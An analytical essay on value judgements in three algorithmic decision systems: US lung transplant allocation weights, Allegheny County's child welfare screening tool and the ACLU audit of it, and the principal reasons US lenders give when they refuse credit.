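Suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as post-transplant survival, and survival three times as important as efficiency. To be consistent, she should call urgency six times as important as efficiency, but she says four. A standard way to find a compromise is to multiply each item's three ratios (counting 1 for the comparison with itself) and take the cube root. For urgency this gives the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. Survival gets 1.14 and efficiency 0.44. Dividing each result by their total gives weights of 56%, 32% and 12%.

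In 2020, 196 people took part, 44% of them professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% patients. They spent eight minutes on average. Alcorn weighted six groups of participants equally and found that priority for children ranked first and efficiency last. Only the hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Every group wanted post-transplant survival to count for more than it did in the old score, and the general public would have almost reversed the old balance, giving 36% to urgency and 64% to survival.

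| Attribute | Implied by the old rules | 2020 exercise | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 7% | 18% | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Post-transplant survival | 3% | 19% | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Candidate biology | 5% | 18% | 15 | 14.1666 |
| Child | 4% | 22% | 20 | 18.8889 |
| Prior living donor | none | 11% | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 10 | 15.0000 |

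(The 4% for age in the old rules comes from adult donors' lungs, for which adults had priority over children.)

The lung committee, whose doctors, patients and other members draft the rules, had doubts about the exercise. One member asked whether fewer than 200 people could represent everyone concerned, and staff replied that the exercise was never meant as an opinion survey. Some patients had found it stressful and felt they were "playing God". Another member was unsettled to see that the committee's own answers made one day of waiting-list survival worth 47 nautical miles, compared with 1.2 under the old rules. The member would have answered differently if the questions had included such numbers.

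Participants in the exercise weighted survival in the first year after transplant, which the committee's chair considered almost a given. The 2023 score uses five-year survival, which they never weighted. The network treated their answers as one input, alongside the committee's own priorities, the law and computer simulations, and I think the answers could not have justified a much larger role.

The committee's minutes also record members' reasons for the weights, which the numbers alone don't show. Members debated at length why a child should come before a sicker adult. One wasn't sure how to justify it, given that only about half of patients under 18 survive five years. Others appealed to "fair innings", the idea that everyone should have a chance at a similar length of life, so a 14-year-old has a stronger claim than someone who has already had 50 years. In an informal poll, 13 of 15 members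 put children ahead of medical urgency. Parents and older patients can read this argument and judge it for themselves.

### More transplants, longer flights and skipped patients

The first results were good. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* compares the year before the change with the year after it. For every 100 years that patients together spent on the list (100 patient-years), transplants rose from 281 to 327, and removals because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17. Valapour and colleagues report that deaths among adults fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 but rose to 16.2 in 2024. The researchers suggest that the rise may be temporary, since the sickest patients now leave the list quickly. Before-and-after figures also can't isolate the effect of the score, because other things changed too. Hospitals recovered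 lungs from 421 more donors in 2024 than in 2023, which would have helped patients under any formula.

OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* found that transplants for patients with type O blood initially fell from 308 to 276 under the new score, while the total rose. The old rules had given priority to patients whose blood type exactly matched the donor's, which kept type O lungs for type O patients, who could use no others. The network changed the blood-type scale in September 2023, less than seven months after the launch. Type O patients still had the lowest transplant rate in 2024, at 271 per 100 patient-years compared with 908 for type AB.

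Lungs also began to travel much further. In 2019, 14% of transplants used lungs from a hospital at least 500 miles away, and in 2024 half did. Offers became slower to organise because the patients near the top of each list came from more hospitals. In the summary of a board meeting on 7 November, OPTN (2025) put the increase in hospitals per list at 50%. Procurement organisations can avoid the delay by skipping people on the list and offering the lungs to a hospital that is likely to accept them. The network calls this "allocation out of sequence", and in 2024 it happened with about 15% of lungs.

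Skipping candidates may save some lungs that would otherwise go unused. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) associates the practice with medically complex lungs and less urgent recipients. Skipping also means that lungs aren't always allocated in the published order.

It is less clear that the new score caused the increase. An HRSA official argued that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new rules had changed allocation more than in the West. But lungs were the first organ to get this kind of score, and skipping had also become more common for other organs. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that skipping occurred in 19% of all transplants from deceased donors in 2024, six times the rate a few years earlier. A wider cause, such as sharing organs over longer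 distances, may explain the increase for both lungs and other organs.

### From 10 points to 15 for efficiency

In October 2025 HRSA documented the rise in skipping, and the network's board told the lung committee to consider simpler logistics. The committee looked at simulations of three new distance curves, each with several weights for efficiency (OPTN 2025, minutes for 17 November). With the second curve and a weight of 15, the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14, and lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. With the third curve, deaths began to rise even at the existing weight of 10.

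Skipping was already declining by then, and members wanted three to six more months of data. One pointed out that working through the first 20 places could take 11 hours because of the time hospitals were allowed for answering, however close together they were. Twelve members voted for no change. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if they had to. Nine picked the second curve with a weight of 15, and three abstained.

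Three days later the board adopted that fallback as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN's meeting summary (2025). OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) confirms that the network raised efficiency from 10 to 15 points and reduced the other weights proportionally. Each is now 85/90 of its old value, so 25 became 23.6111. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

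Five points can change who gets the lungs. Suppose patient A has ratings of 0.5 for waiting-list survival, 0.5 for post-transplant survival and 0.4 for efficiency. Patient B has 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in the same order, and both have zero for everything else.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 + 12.5 + 4 = **29.0** | 11.81 + 11.81 + 6 = **29.61** |
| B | 10 + 12.5 + 6 = **28.5** | 9.44 + 11.81 + 9 = **30.25** |

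On the current scales, these ratings mean that A can expect to live about 74 days of the next year without a transplant and is 850 nautical miles from the donor. B can expect to live about 97 days and is 650 nautical miles away. A comes first under the old weights and B under the new ones.

The example keeps the ratings fixed, but the board replaced the distance curve when it changed the weights. On the old curve, which was much flatter over these distances, A and B would have had efficiency ratings of about 0.76 and 0.80. A would have led by 32.6 to 30.5 under the old weights and by 35.0 to 33.3 under the new ones. B comes first only with both changes. Someone who compared only the two published tables of weights would underestimate how much the board had changed.

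Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the new rules with data on 3,917 adult patients. According to the trade magazine RT, 23.9% of the patients ranked in the top ten under the previous rules dropped out of it, and type O patients lost the most priority. So the board's fix for a logistical problem partly undid the 2023 correction.

Because the weights are public, critics could make specific objections. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two directors of a Florida transplant programme object that older patients with scarred lungs, who already get fewer points for long-term survival, will now also lose offers from distant donors. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wants to reverse the change, or else take all five points from children and leave the other weights alone. Sinha is wrong that no adult, however ill, could overcome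 the 15 points children would keep, because the published formula would give an adult expected to live ten days 22.8 points for urgency. But the proposal is serious, and it shows that cutting every other weight in proportion was a choice.

Several commenters also complain about the procedure. The board asked for public comments only after it had decided, and Sinha doubts that a change which took almost six months to implement was an emergency. People could see exactly what they had lost because the network published its numbers, but they had no say before the decision.

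### Choices inside the survival estimates

Almost half of the points depend on predictions, and predictive models usually involve technical choices with moral consequences. The waiting-list model starts with a survival curve for a baseline patient. It multiplies each of the patient's characteristics, such as age, oxygen needs and walking distance, by a coefficient and adds up the results. It then raises *e* to the power of this sum to get an exponent for the baseline curve. In HRSA's example, a 51-year-old with emphysema has an exponent of 3.06, so on a day when 99% of baseline patients would still be alive, her chance of being alive is 97%. Adding up her chances for all 365 days gives her expected days of survival during the year.

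The seemingly statistical choice of how far ahead to predict survival affects how much age matters. Among people who had transplants in 2017–2019, 87.5% of those aged 65 or over survived the first year, compared with about 90% of younger adults. After five years, survival was 53% for the oldest group and about 67% for those aged 35 to 49. By moving from one year to five, the network shifted priority away from older patients without giving age a weight of its own. Transplant rates for people over 65 levelled off between 2022 and 2024, and Valapour and colleagues suggest that the longer horizon may be part of the reason. In 2020, one committee member had warned that the available data couldn't predict whether a patient would live five years. Staff from the transplant registry said that age was the strongest predictor, so I suspect that the estimate largely measures age.

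Other choices are harder to notice. When a test result is missing, the software fills in a normal value for some characteristics and the least beneficial value for others, so an incomplete file may help one patient and hurt another. Children under 12 all get the same score for post-transplant survival and one of two fixed scores for urgency, instead of individual estimates.

The estimates can also be wrong for a whole group of patients. In May 2025, the lung committee heard that patients with diseases of the lungs' blood vessels were more likely than others to die or become too ill for surgery, even after a review board had granted them extra points. OPTN (2025) recorded the concern that the score might not capture how urgent their cases were. If so, changing the weight on urgency from 23.6 points to 25 would not fix the problem, because the software would still multiply that weight by a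 wrong estimate of their urgency.

### Why one patient is still waiting

A woman who has been on the waiting list for eight months might ask why she hasn't had a transplant, when two thirds of adult patients now get one within three months. She can look up every weight and calculate most of her score, but that won't explain her wait, because her points for efficiency change with each donor's location and her rank for each donor's lungs depends on who else could use them.

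Her chance of a transplant also depends on her hospital. A high score does her little good if surgeons there keep turning down lungs on her behalf. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) explains that hospitals differ in which patients they put on the list and which organs they accept. For kidneys, one large study found a 16-fold difference between hospitals in how quickly patients get a transplant. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds that lung patients are also at a disadvantage if their hospital is cautious about accepting organs.

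She may also have been skipped. HRSA told the lung committee that allocation out of sequence had affected about 90% of patients on the waitlist, apparently counting all organs. A member replied that nobody had shown whether being skipped made a patient more likely to die.

To explain her wait, somebody would need to go through the lists she appeared on and tell her who was ahead of her and why, which offers her hospital declined, and when a procurement organisation passed her over. Some of this might give her grounds for a complaint, and some might help her get lungs sooner. For example, if the hospital's caution is the main obstacle, she could join the list at a second hospital or ask her surgeons to consider a wider range of donors. She would not think of either option from reading the weights.

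## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County: value judgements in technical choices

The weights in the lung formula are clearly priorities. Value judgements are harder to recognise when they look like decisions about statistics or screen design, as many did in a program that helps decide which families a child welfare investigator visits.

When someone phones the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener decides whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, such as ordinary neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, the county can choose whether to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide on these other reports.

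The tool draws on county records about the children and adults named in the report. For each child, it estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. It turns each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and uses the highest score in the household. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's Department of Human Services, describes what the screener then sees:

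| Highest score | Children's ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1–12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Dismiss |
| Any other case | | The score | None |

The tool advises the people who make the decisions. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. In one early study, they overrode about a quarter of the supposedly mandatory investigations. But they have to justify any departure from the high-risk default in writing, so the label has some influence. The investigator who visits the family and the caseworkers who deal with the family later never see the score.

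### The audit

In 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the county for the data behind the tool and analysed it with the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) published the results as *The Devil is in the Details*. The county provided the weights of several versions of the tool, three months of scores from early 2021, and about 82,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one report. The auditors recalculated the scores under different display rules and retrained the model without certain kinds of data. They mostly studied the version in use in July 2021, which the county had replaced by the time they published. Their figures therefore show how that version would have treated families from 2010 to 2014, and only suggest how later versions treat families now.

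The audit opens with a footnote from the developers' 2017 report, which called a cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". The auditors argue that choices like this are in effect policy decisions. The cut-off could have determined whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis made an investigation more likely, and no public body had debated it. The developers later told the Associated Press that the footnote referred to their exploration of more than 800 variables more than five years earlier, but this doesn't justify the cut-off.

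### Removal as a stand-in for harm

No database records which children have actually suffered abuse or neglect. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' methodology for the second version, acknowledges this and describes a model that predicts court-ordered removal instead. This choice relies on past caseworkers and judges having recognised which children needed protection. If they removed children from poor or Black families too readily, the model will rate similar families as riskier. The model also learned only from families the county had investigated, much as a lender's software learns only from approved borrowers. The tool's advice also influences the outcome used to check its accuracy, because a child whom nobody visits is unlikely to be removed.

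Allegheny County DHS raised the problem publicly by including the question "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?" in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The first version of the tool predicted both removal and whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped the re-report prediction because high scores could reflect custody disputes with repeated calls, and because Black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage.

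To check whether removal is related to harm, the developers compared the scores with hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. This is real evidence for the county, though the ratio was 1.60 for non-Black children and only 1.23 for Black children. The developers also looked at cancer, which the tool should not predict, and found no strong link overall. But for non-Black children, the odds of cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, with a margin of error from 1.16 to 2.43. Vaithianathan and colleagues do not comment on this figure, which suggests that something besides abuse may connect high scores with hospital visits.

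The audit did not retrain the model on a different target, so it can't show how many families would have received another score.

### From a probability to "high risk"

A score of 20 means that the child's probability of removal is in the top 5% of the records used to test the model, not that removal is nearly certain. The next 5% get 19. In the developers' test, about 55% of the children who scored 20 went into care within two years. An earlier study of the tool put the figure below half and described the division into twentieths as "not a principled decision".

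The county could have shown screeners the probability itself, which would have reminded them how often the prediction is wrong. The wording probably matters most for extreme scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones, but rarely changed their decisions to match.

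The cut-off of 18 also balances two kinds of mistake, like the lender's threshold. In the developers' test, 23.8% of reports received the high-risk label. Of these, 47.6% led to a child going into care within two years, and they made up 53.7% of all reports that ended this way. So just over half of the labelled families kept their children at home for those two years, while almost half of the removals involved families without the label. The methodology gives these rates but not how many unnecessary visits the county would accept to find one more child in danger.

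The county has also changed the cut-offs for the low-risk label without needing to change the model. In 2019 the label required a score below 11 and no child under 12, and it covered 4% of reports. By 2024 it required only a score of 12 or lower and no child under 7, so dismissal became the default for more families.

### One child's score for the whole household

The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the youngest child, but the screener sees only "high-risk protocol", which appears because of the oldest child's score.

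A good argument for this rule is that the screener ought to know if the 15-year-old is in danger. County staff have to assess every child in the household, under a policy older than the tool, and the developers called the choice of which child to list as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". But the screener could be shown all three scores. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool by the same developers, describes a display that listed each child's score and made the highest one most prominent.

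Using the highest score among a family's children works against larger families. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of children's records. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of reaching 18, and a family with three would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share many of the same records, so the real difference is smaller.

The household rule also widens the racial gap in scores. When the auditors scored children individually, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. Under the household rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, against 20% of non-Black households. (A household counts as Black here if the county recorded anyone in the report as Black.) Family size does not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same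 number of children.

### Records that barely improve the prediction

The county wanted screeners to "make decisions based on as much information as possible". Its database includes records of jail stays, juvenile probation and publicly funded treatment for mental illness or addiction, which the county calls behavioural health. The auditors asked how much some of these records contributed.

They used the developers' main measure of accuracy, the "area under the curve" (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen child who was later removed a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not, so a coin toss would achieve 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.739 with all its data and 0.737 without juvenile probation records, which means it would rank about two fewer pairs in a thousand correctly. Dropping the behavioural health records, or all the disputed records together,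 lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

The records used had a greater effect on the families concerned. Juvenile probation data flagged 27% of the reports about Black households and 9% of the others. Removing these data would have reduced the share of flagged families labelled high-risk by over 10%. The auditors also found children whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used behavioural health services. That difference added between zero and three points to a child's score, and three points can raise a score from 15 to the high-risk cut-off of 18. People who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in the behavioural health records.

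The county defends using data related to disability in *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, an Associated Press story carried by Youth Today. It says the data can be "predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need additional support. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability, says in the same story that there is no evidence that disabled parents harm their children more often. Both could be right, because the tool predicts removal rather than harm, and agencies may remove children from disabled parents more readily.

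The AUC does not settle the question either. It averages over all scores, so a small overall loss could hide a larger one near the cut-off, and Vaithianathan and colleagues say that the county cares more about how well the tool separates high-risk from low-risk children. However, the developers had already accepted small losses. In their tests, a more complex model achieved an AUC of 0.763, but they chose a simpler one with 0.760, partly because it was easier to maintain. The difference was within the margin of error. If ease of maintenance could justify a loss of that size, the county needed a reason why fairness to people who had used public services could not justify one too.

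### A past that never expires

Some variables record whether a person has *ever* been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. They still count a night a parent spent in jail 20 years ago, even if there was no conviction. The auditors object that such variables leave families no recourse, since nothing a parent does now can change them.

A time limit was an obvious alternative, since the developers' own list of variables also counts months in jail during the last one, two or three years. In the audit's data, the permanent jail variable affected 65% of Black households and 40% of others. Removing all the "ever" variables again lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Among reports naming at least five people, it modestly narrowed the gap between Black and non-Black households in recommended investigations, from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. The better reason to drop these variables, even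 if the racial gap stayed the same, is that people should be able to leave their past behind.

Families can't easily correct mistakes either. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have developmental disabilities, took their dehydrated baby to hospital after she refused her bottles, and child welfare officials placed her in foster care. The couple wondered whether the tool had singled them out, but the county would not disclose any score. A hospital's report about a malnourished baby might well have led to a visit even without the tool, but the Hackneys could not find out whether it had played a part, let alone check the records behind any score.

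### The county's defence

Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review from the philosopher Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) argue that the software can only be fairly compared with existing practice, which has its own errors and biases, because screeners will make these decisions with or without it. They hold that predictive models make fewer mistakes than checklists or even very good professionals, and that the models' error rates are easier to measure. Fewer mistakes mean that fewer families suffer unwarranted suspicion and fewer children go without protection. The reviewers conclude that not using the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise "significant ethical issues".

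Dare and Gambrill took racial bias in the data seriously. A policing model trained on biased searches may send officers to search the same people again. They thought the county's tool was different because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and an offer of help. Their conditions for approving it included training, monitoring, adequate funding and supportive interventions. They also wanted rules on using information about people who were not the main concern of a call.

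In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county agreed with the conclusion and promised training and two outside evaluations. It did not consider consent or relatives' privacy relevant, because screeners could already look up the same data. It also promised that the score would "never override" a worker's clinical judgement. This promise is hard to reconcile with an earlier version of the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, which says that staff must investigate when a score reaches the highest levels.

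The county reports better results than before. According to the same page, screeners used to dismiss 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigate 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a study in which Stanford researchers found that investigations shifted from low-risk to high-risk children. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% in that study and by 46% in another, though the county marks only the second result as statistically significant. The Stanford team's first evaluation was less favourable. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* quotes it as finding that accuracy had improved for children the county investigated but "may have slightly decreased" for those it did not.

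These findings are compatible with the audit. The evaluations compare people's decisions before and after the tool was introduced, while the audit compares the tool with other ways of building it. The tool may have reduced racial disparities and still have produced larger ones than a slightly different design would have. Dare and Gambrill's own method also requires the second comparison, since a model without probation records is also a plausible alternative. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against the most accurate instrument, but the audit provides one, because the choice between two almost equally accurate models has to rest on something other than accuracy.

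The county has revised the tool several times. The second version dropped data on public benefits and most psychiatric diagnoses, but only because the record formats had changed. According to the audit, the third version used diagnoses again. In 2024 the county announced plans for better training, feedback to screeners on their overrides and possibly separate scores for different outcomes.

The tool was still in use in late 2026. The county's current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", whereas the 2024 account described it as the likelihood of removal. Unless the developers have changed the target, the new wording presents a prediction of removal as a prediction of harm. The department has a new director, Alex Jutca (WPXI, *New Allegheny County Department of Human Services director named*, 2026). In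 ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, the Hackneys' lawyer says that in February 2023 the US Justice Department opened an investigation into possible disability discrimination. The Justice Department does not appear to have announced a result.

### What the published documents left out

Few agencies have published as much about a model as Allegheny County. Its website has a 241-page report, the ethical review and evaluations with unflattering findings. The auditors used these documents to understand the design, and they received the weights and data when they asked. Even so, they needed about two years and individual records on thousands of children to find out what effects the design choices had.

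Most of the choices were public. Anyone could read that the tool took the highest score in a household and counted juvenile probation. But the list of variables does not include the weights, which are "available upon request", and it does not show that the model would predict almost as well without the probation records. Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that even screeners in one study did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some ran it again with slightly altered data to work this out.

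The audit's publication has led to little exchange between the auditors and the county. The auditors asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The county's 2024 review of research on the tool does not list the audit among its references.

The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* says the designers can become "shadow policymakers" unless someone evaluates and publishes the practical effects of their decisions. The developers could have done much of this themselves. Their methodology contains a table that compares four statistical methods by how many families each would label high-risk and how often the label would be right. They could have added a column for a model without probation records and another for scoring each child separately.

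## Credit refusals in the United States: stating the principal reasons

A person refused a loan by a US lender has more rights than the Hackneys, who could not find out whether a score had counted against them. Congress first passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to stop lenders from discriminating against women, and later extended it to race, age and other characteristics. The duty to give reasons dates from amendments made in 1976 (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, refuses to raise a credit limit or worsens an existing customer's terms.

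Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their refusals. It also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to be able to correct wrong information a lender had acted on. The first purpose depends on the stated reasons being faithful, because a lender could otherwise refuse someone over her race and send her an innocent-sounding reason.

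### What counts as a specific reason

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains the duty to give reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

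Lenders can use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. In the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a policy statement for the agencies that enforce the law, the bureau warned lenders against ticking the nearest box when the real reason isn't on the list. Regulation B, its appendix and the circular, which the bureau has since withdrawn, all give examples of reasons that are too vague:

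| What the lender did | Too vague | Specific enough | Where the example comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a low score | "Did not reach our qualifying score" | The factors that lowered the score | Regulation B |
| Counted only references from banks | "Insufficient credit references" | "Insufficient bank references" | Appendix to Regulation B |
| Marked down the applicant's profession | "Insufficient projected income" | The profession | 2023 circular |
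| Cut a credit limit because of where the customer shopped | "Purchasing history" | The type of shop, its location or the goods | 2023 circular |

The last example has a precedent. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If her score was high enough but a loan officer turned her down, the lender has to give the officer's reasons. If a bankruptcy triggered an automatic refusal, the lender has to name the bankruptcy. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to be told the key factors behind any credit score the lender used, but listing them does not satisfy Regulation B. A few missed payments may have lowered her credit score, for example, while the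 lender refused her because she had just changed jobs.

A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan, but it need not explain the connection.

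### Reasons from a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, which sort each of an applicant's characteristics into categories and give each category points. The points reflect how common a category is among people who defaulted compared with people who repaid. For example, if 20% of defaulters but 10% of other borrowers had a credit history shorter than two years, that category gets few points. A statistical procedure adjusts the points so that overlapping characteristics don't count twice, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark.

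Suppose Rosa applies to a lender whose scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 85. She scores 50, so the lender refuses her. To find the principal reasons, the lender compares her points on each factor with an average. The commentary accepts either the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Rosa | Applicants who barely pass | Rosa's shortfall | All applicants | Rosa's shortfall |
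|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 38 | **23** |
| Use of available credit | 20 | 38 | **18** | 40 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 88 | 38 | 103 | 53 |

Rosa falls furthest short on her use of credit when compared with people who barely pass, but on the length of her history when compared with all applicants. Rosa's details and the scorecard are the same in both comparisons. The order changes because people who barely pass tend to have fairly short histories themselves, so hers is less unusual among them.

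The difference matters to her because she can pay down her cards but can only wait for her credit history to get longer. The lender could list all three factors, but a large model may use dozens. If the lender names only four, the comparison group can determine which four she hears about. The commentary does not require the lender to tell her which group it used.

It also lets lenders calculate the averages either when they develop the scorecard or while they are using it, so Rosa's lender could compare her with people who applied years ago. Lenders may also use any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. Because the two comparisons can produce different results, this gives lenders considerable freedom.

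The comparison with people who barely pass seems closer to what Rosa wants to know, because it focuses on applicants who got the credit she was refused. But it doesn't show her how to get approved. If she matched their average for use of credit, she would have 68 points. If she also matched their average for length of history, she would have 83, and the lender would still refuse her.

### The same choice in machine learning

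On a scorecard, each factor adds its points whatever the applicant's other characteristics are. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so lenders need another way to work out how much each factor contributed to a bad score. A common solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The lender takes a reference applicant who would pass and replaces her characteristics with the refused applicant's, one at a time, recording how much the predicted risk changes at each step. These changes depend on the order of the replacements, so the method averages them over all possible orders.

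Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. Omar has high card balances and a missed payment, and the model estimates his risk at 40%. The reference applicant has neither problem, and her risk is 5%. High balances alone would raise her risk to 10%, and a missed payment alone would raise it to 15%.

- If the lender changes the balances first, they add 5 percentage points and the missed payment adds 30.
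- If it changes the missed payment first, that adds 10 points and the balances add 25.

On average, the missed payment accounts for 20 points and the balances for 15, so the missed payment is the main reason for Omar's refusal. But the lender could have chosen a different reference applicant, with low balances and a missed payment. Her risk is 15%, so she also passes. Omar differs from her only in his balances, which now account for the whole 25-point gap.

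*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation. One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. When this applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the delinquency was the largest reason for the bad score. Credit use became the largest reason when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

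Both explanations are faithful, in the sense that they correctly describe how the same model treats the same applicant compared with someone else. A lender therefore could not choose which one to send by testing for faithfulness alone.

The reference can be far from the approval limit. In an example from *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), the lender approves anyone with a risk of up to 25%, but the reference, a composite of the 75th percentile of each characteristic taken separately, has a risk of only 1.6%. For one refused applicant, the age of the credit history accounts for nearly 60% of the gap from this nearly ideal borrower, and recent credit inquiries account for about 31%. A lender relying on this method would need to check that it produces roughly the same reasons as one of the comparisons in the commentary.

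Lenders also have to decide what counts as one factor. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use as a single factor, because any two of these determine the third. A lender that counted them separately might split one large reason into three small ones, some or all of which could then be left off a list of four reasons.

Even a well-chosen Shapley value shows only how the model used a factor. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that high card use may add little information about risk once the lender knows about an applicant's missed payments and credit inquiries, but the model may still give it heavy weight. "Use of available credit" would then accurately explain why the model refused the applicant, even though it was a weak reason to refuse.

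### From a reason to a plan

The best-known critique of these notices is *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). It treats principal reasons and counterfactuals together because both pick out a few factors and leave out the rest. The two have different purposes, so principal reasons may name something the applicant can't change, while a counterfactual may leave out a factor that weighed heavily against her. Regulation B does not set an exact method for choosing reasons, and Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use the two comparisons in the commentary.

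They argue that people can use either kind of explanation only if several assumptions hold. One is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant only that his income is too low. Anything he does to raise his income will also affect his length of employment. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment resets, so he might still be refused with the higher income. If he stays and waits for a raise, his length of employment grows, and a smaller raise may be enough.

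Another assumption is that the lender can compare changes in different factors from how much they vary in its data. Incomes in the data may differ by tens of thousands of dollars, but the lender can't tell from that how hard it would be for this applicant to earn $5,000 more. If earning it would take six months of gruelling work, and staying in the same job for six more months would also get him the loan, he might as well wait. If he needs the money now and has a better job offer, income is the more useful factor to mention. The lender can't know which factor is more useful to him without learning much more about his life.

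The explanation also leaves out decisions that other institutions make about him. Extra shifts might get him a loan but lose him a housing benefit. It also assumes that the model will stay the same while he follows the advice, that the outcome is a yes or no, and that more of a favourable factor always helps. Sudjianto and Burakov built an exception to the last assumption into their simulation, in which an older credit file was a good sign for some applicants and a bad sign for others, depending on how much of their credit they used. If a lender with such a model gave "length of credit history" as a reason, the applicant would naturally, and perhaps wrongly, take it to mean that the history was too short.

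Barocas and colleagues conclude from this that a lender that wants to give useful advice must either decide what is good for the applicant or collect more private information to find out what she wants. Either way, the lender gains power by choosing what to tell her. For example, a bank that earns interest on card balances has little incentive to tell Rosa to pay hers off when it could just as lawfully emphasise her short history. More explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, would reduce this power, but companies may refuse to provide them because an outsider with enough answers could reconstruct the model.

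A lender could improve its stated reasons while revealing very little. It could add the direction of a factor and the applicant's own figure ("You are using 53% of your available credit, which is too high"), and say whom it compared her with. It could also add advice, which the loan scenarios in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) word in different ways. One version gives only the number of credit inquiries that would have changed the decision. Another adds that applying for new loans increases the number, and a third refers more loosely to activities that require an inquiry.

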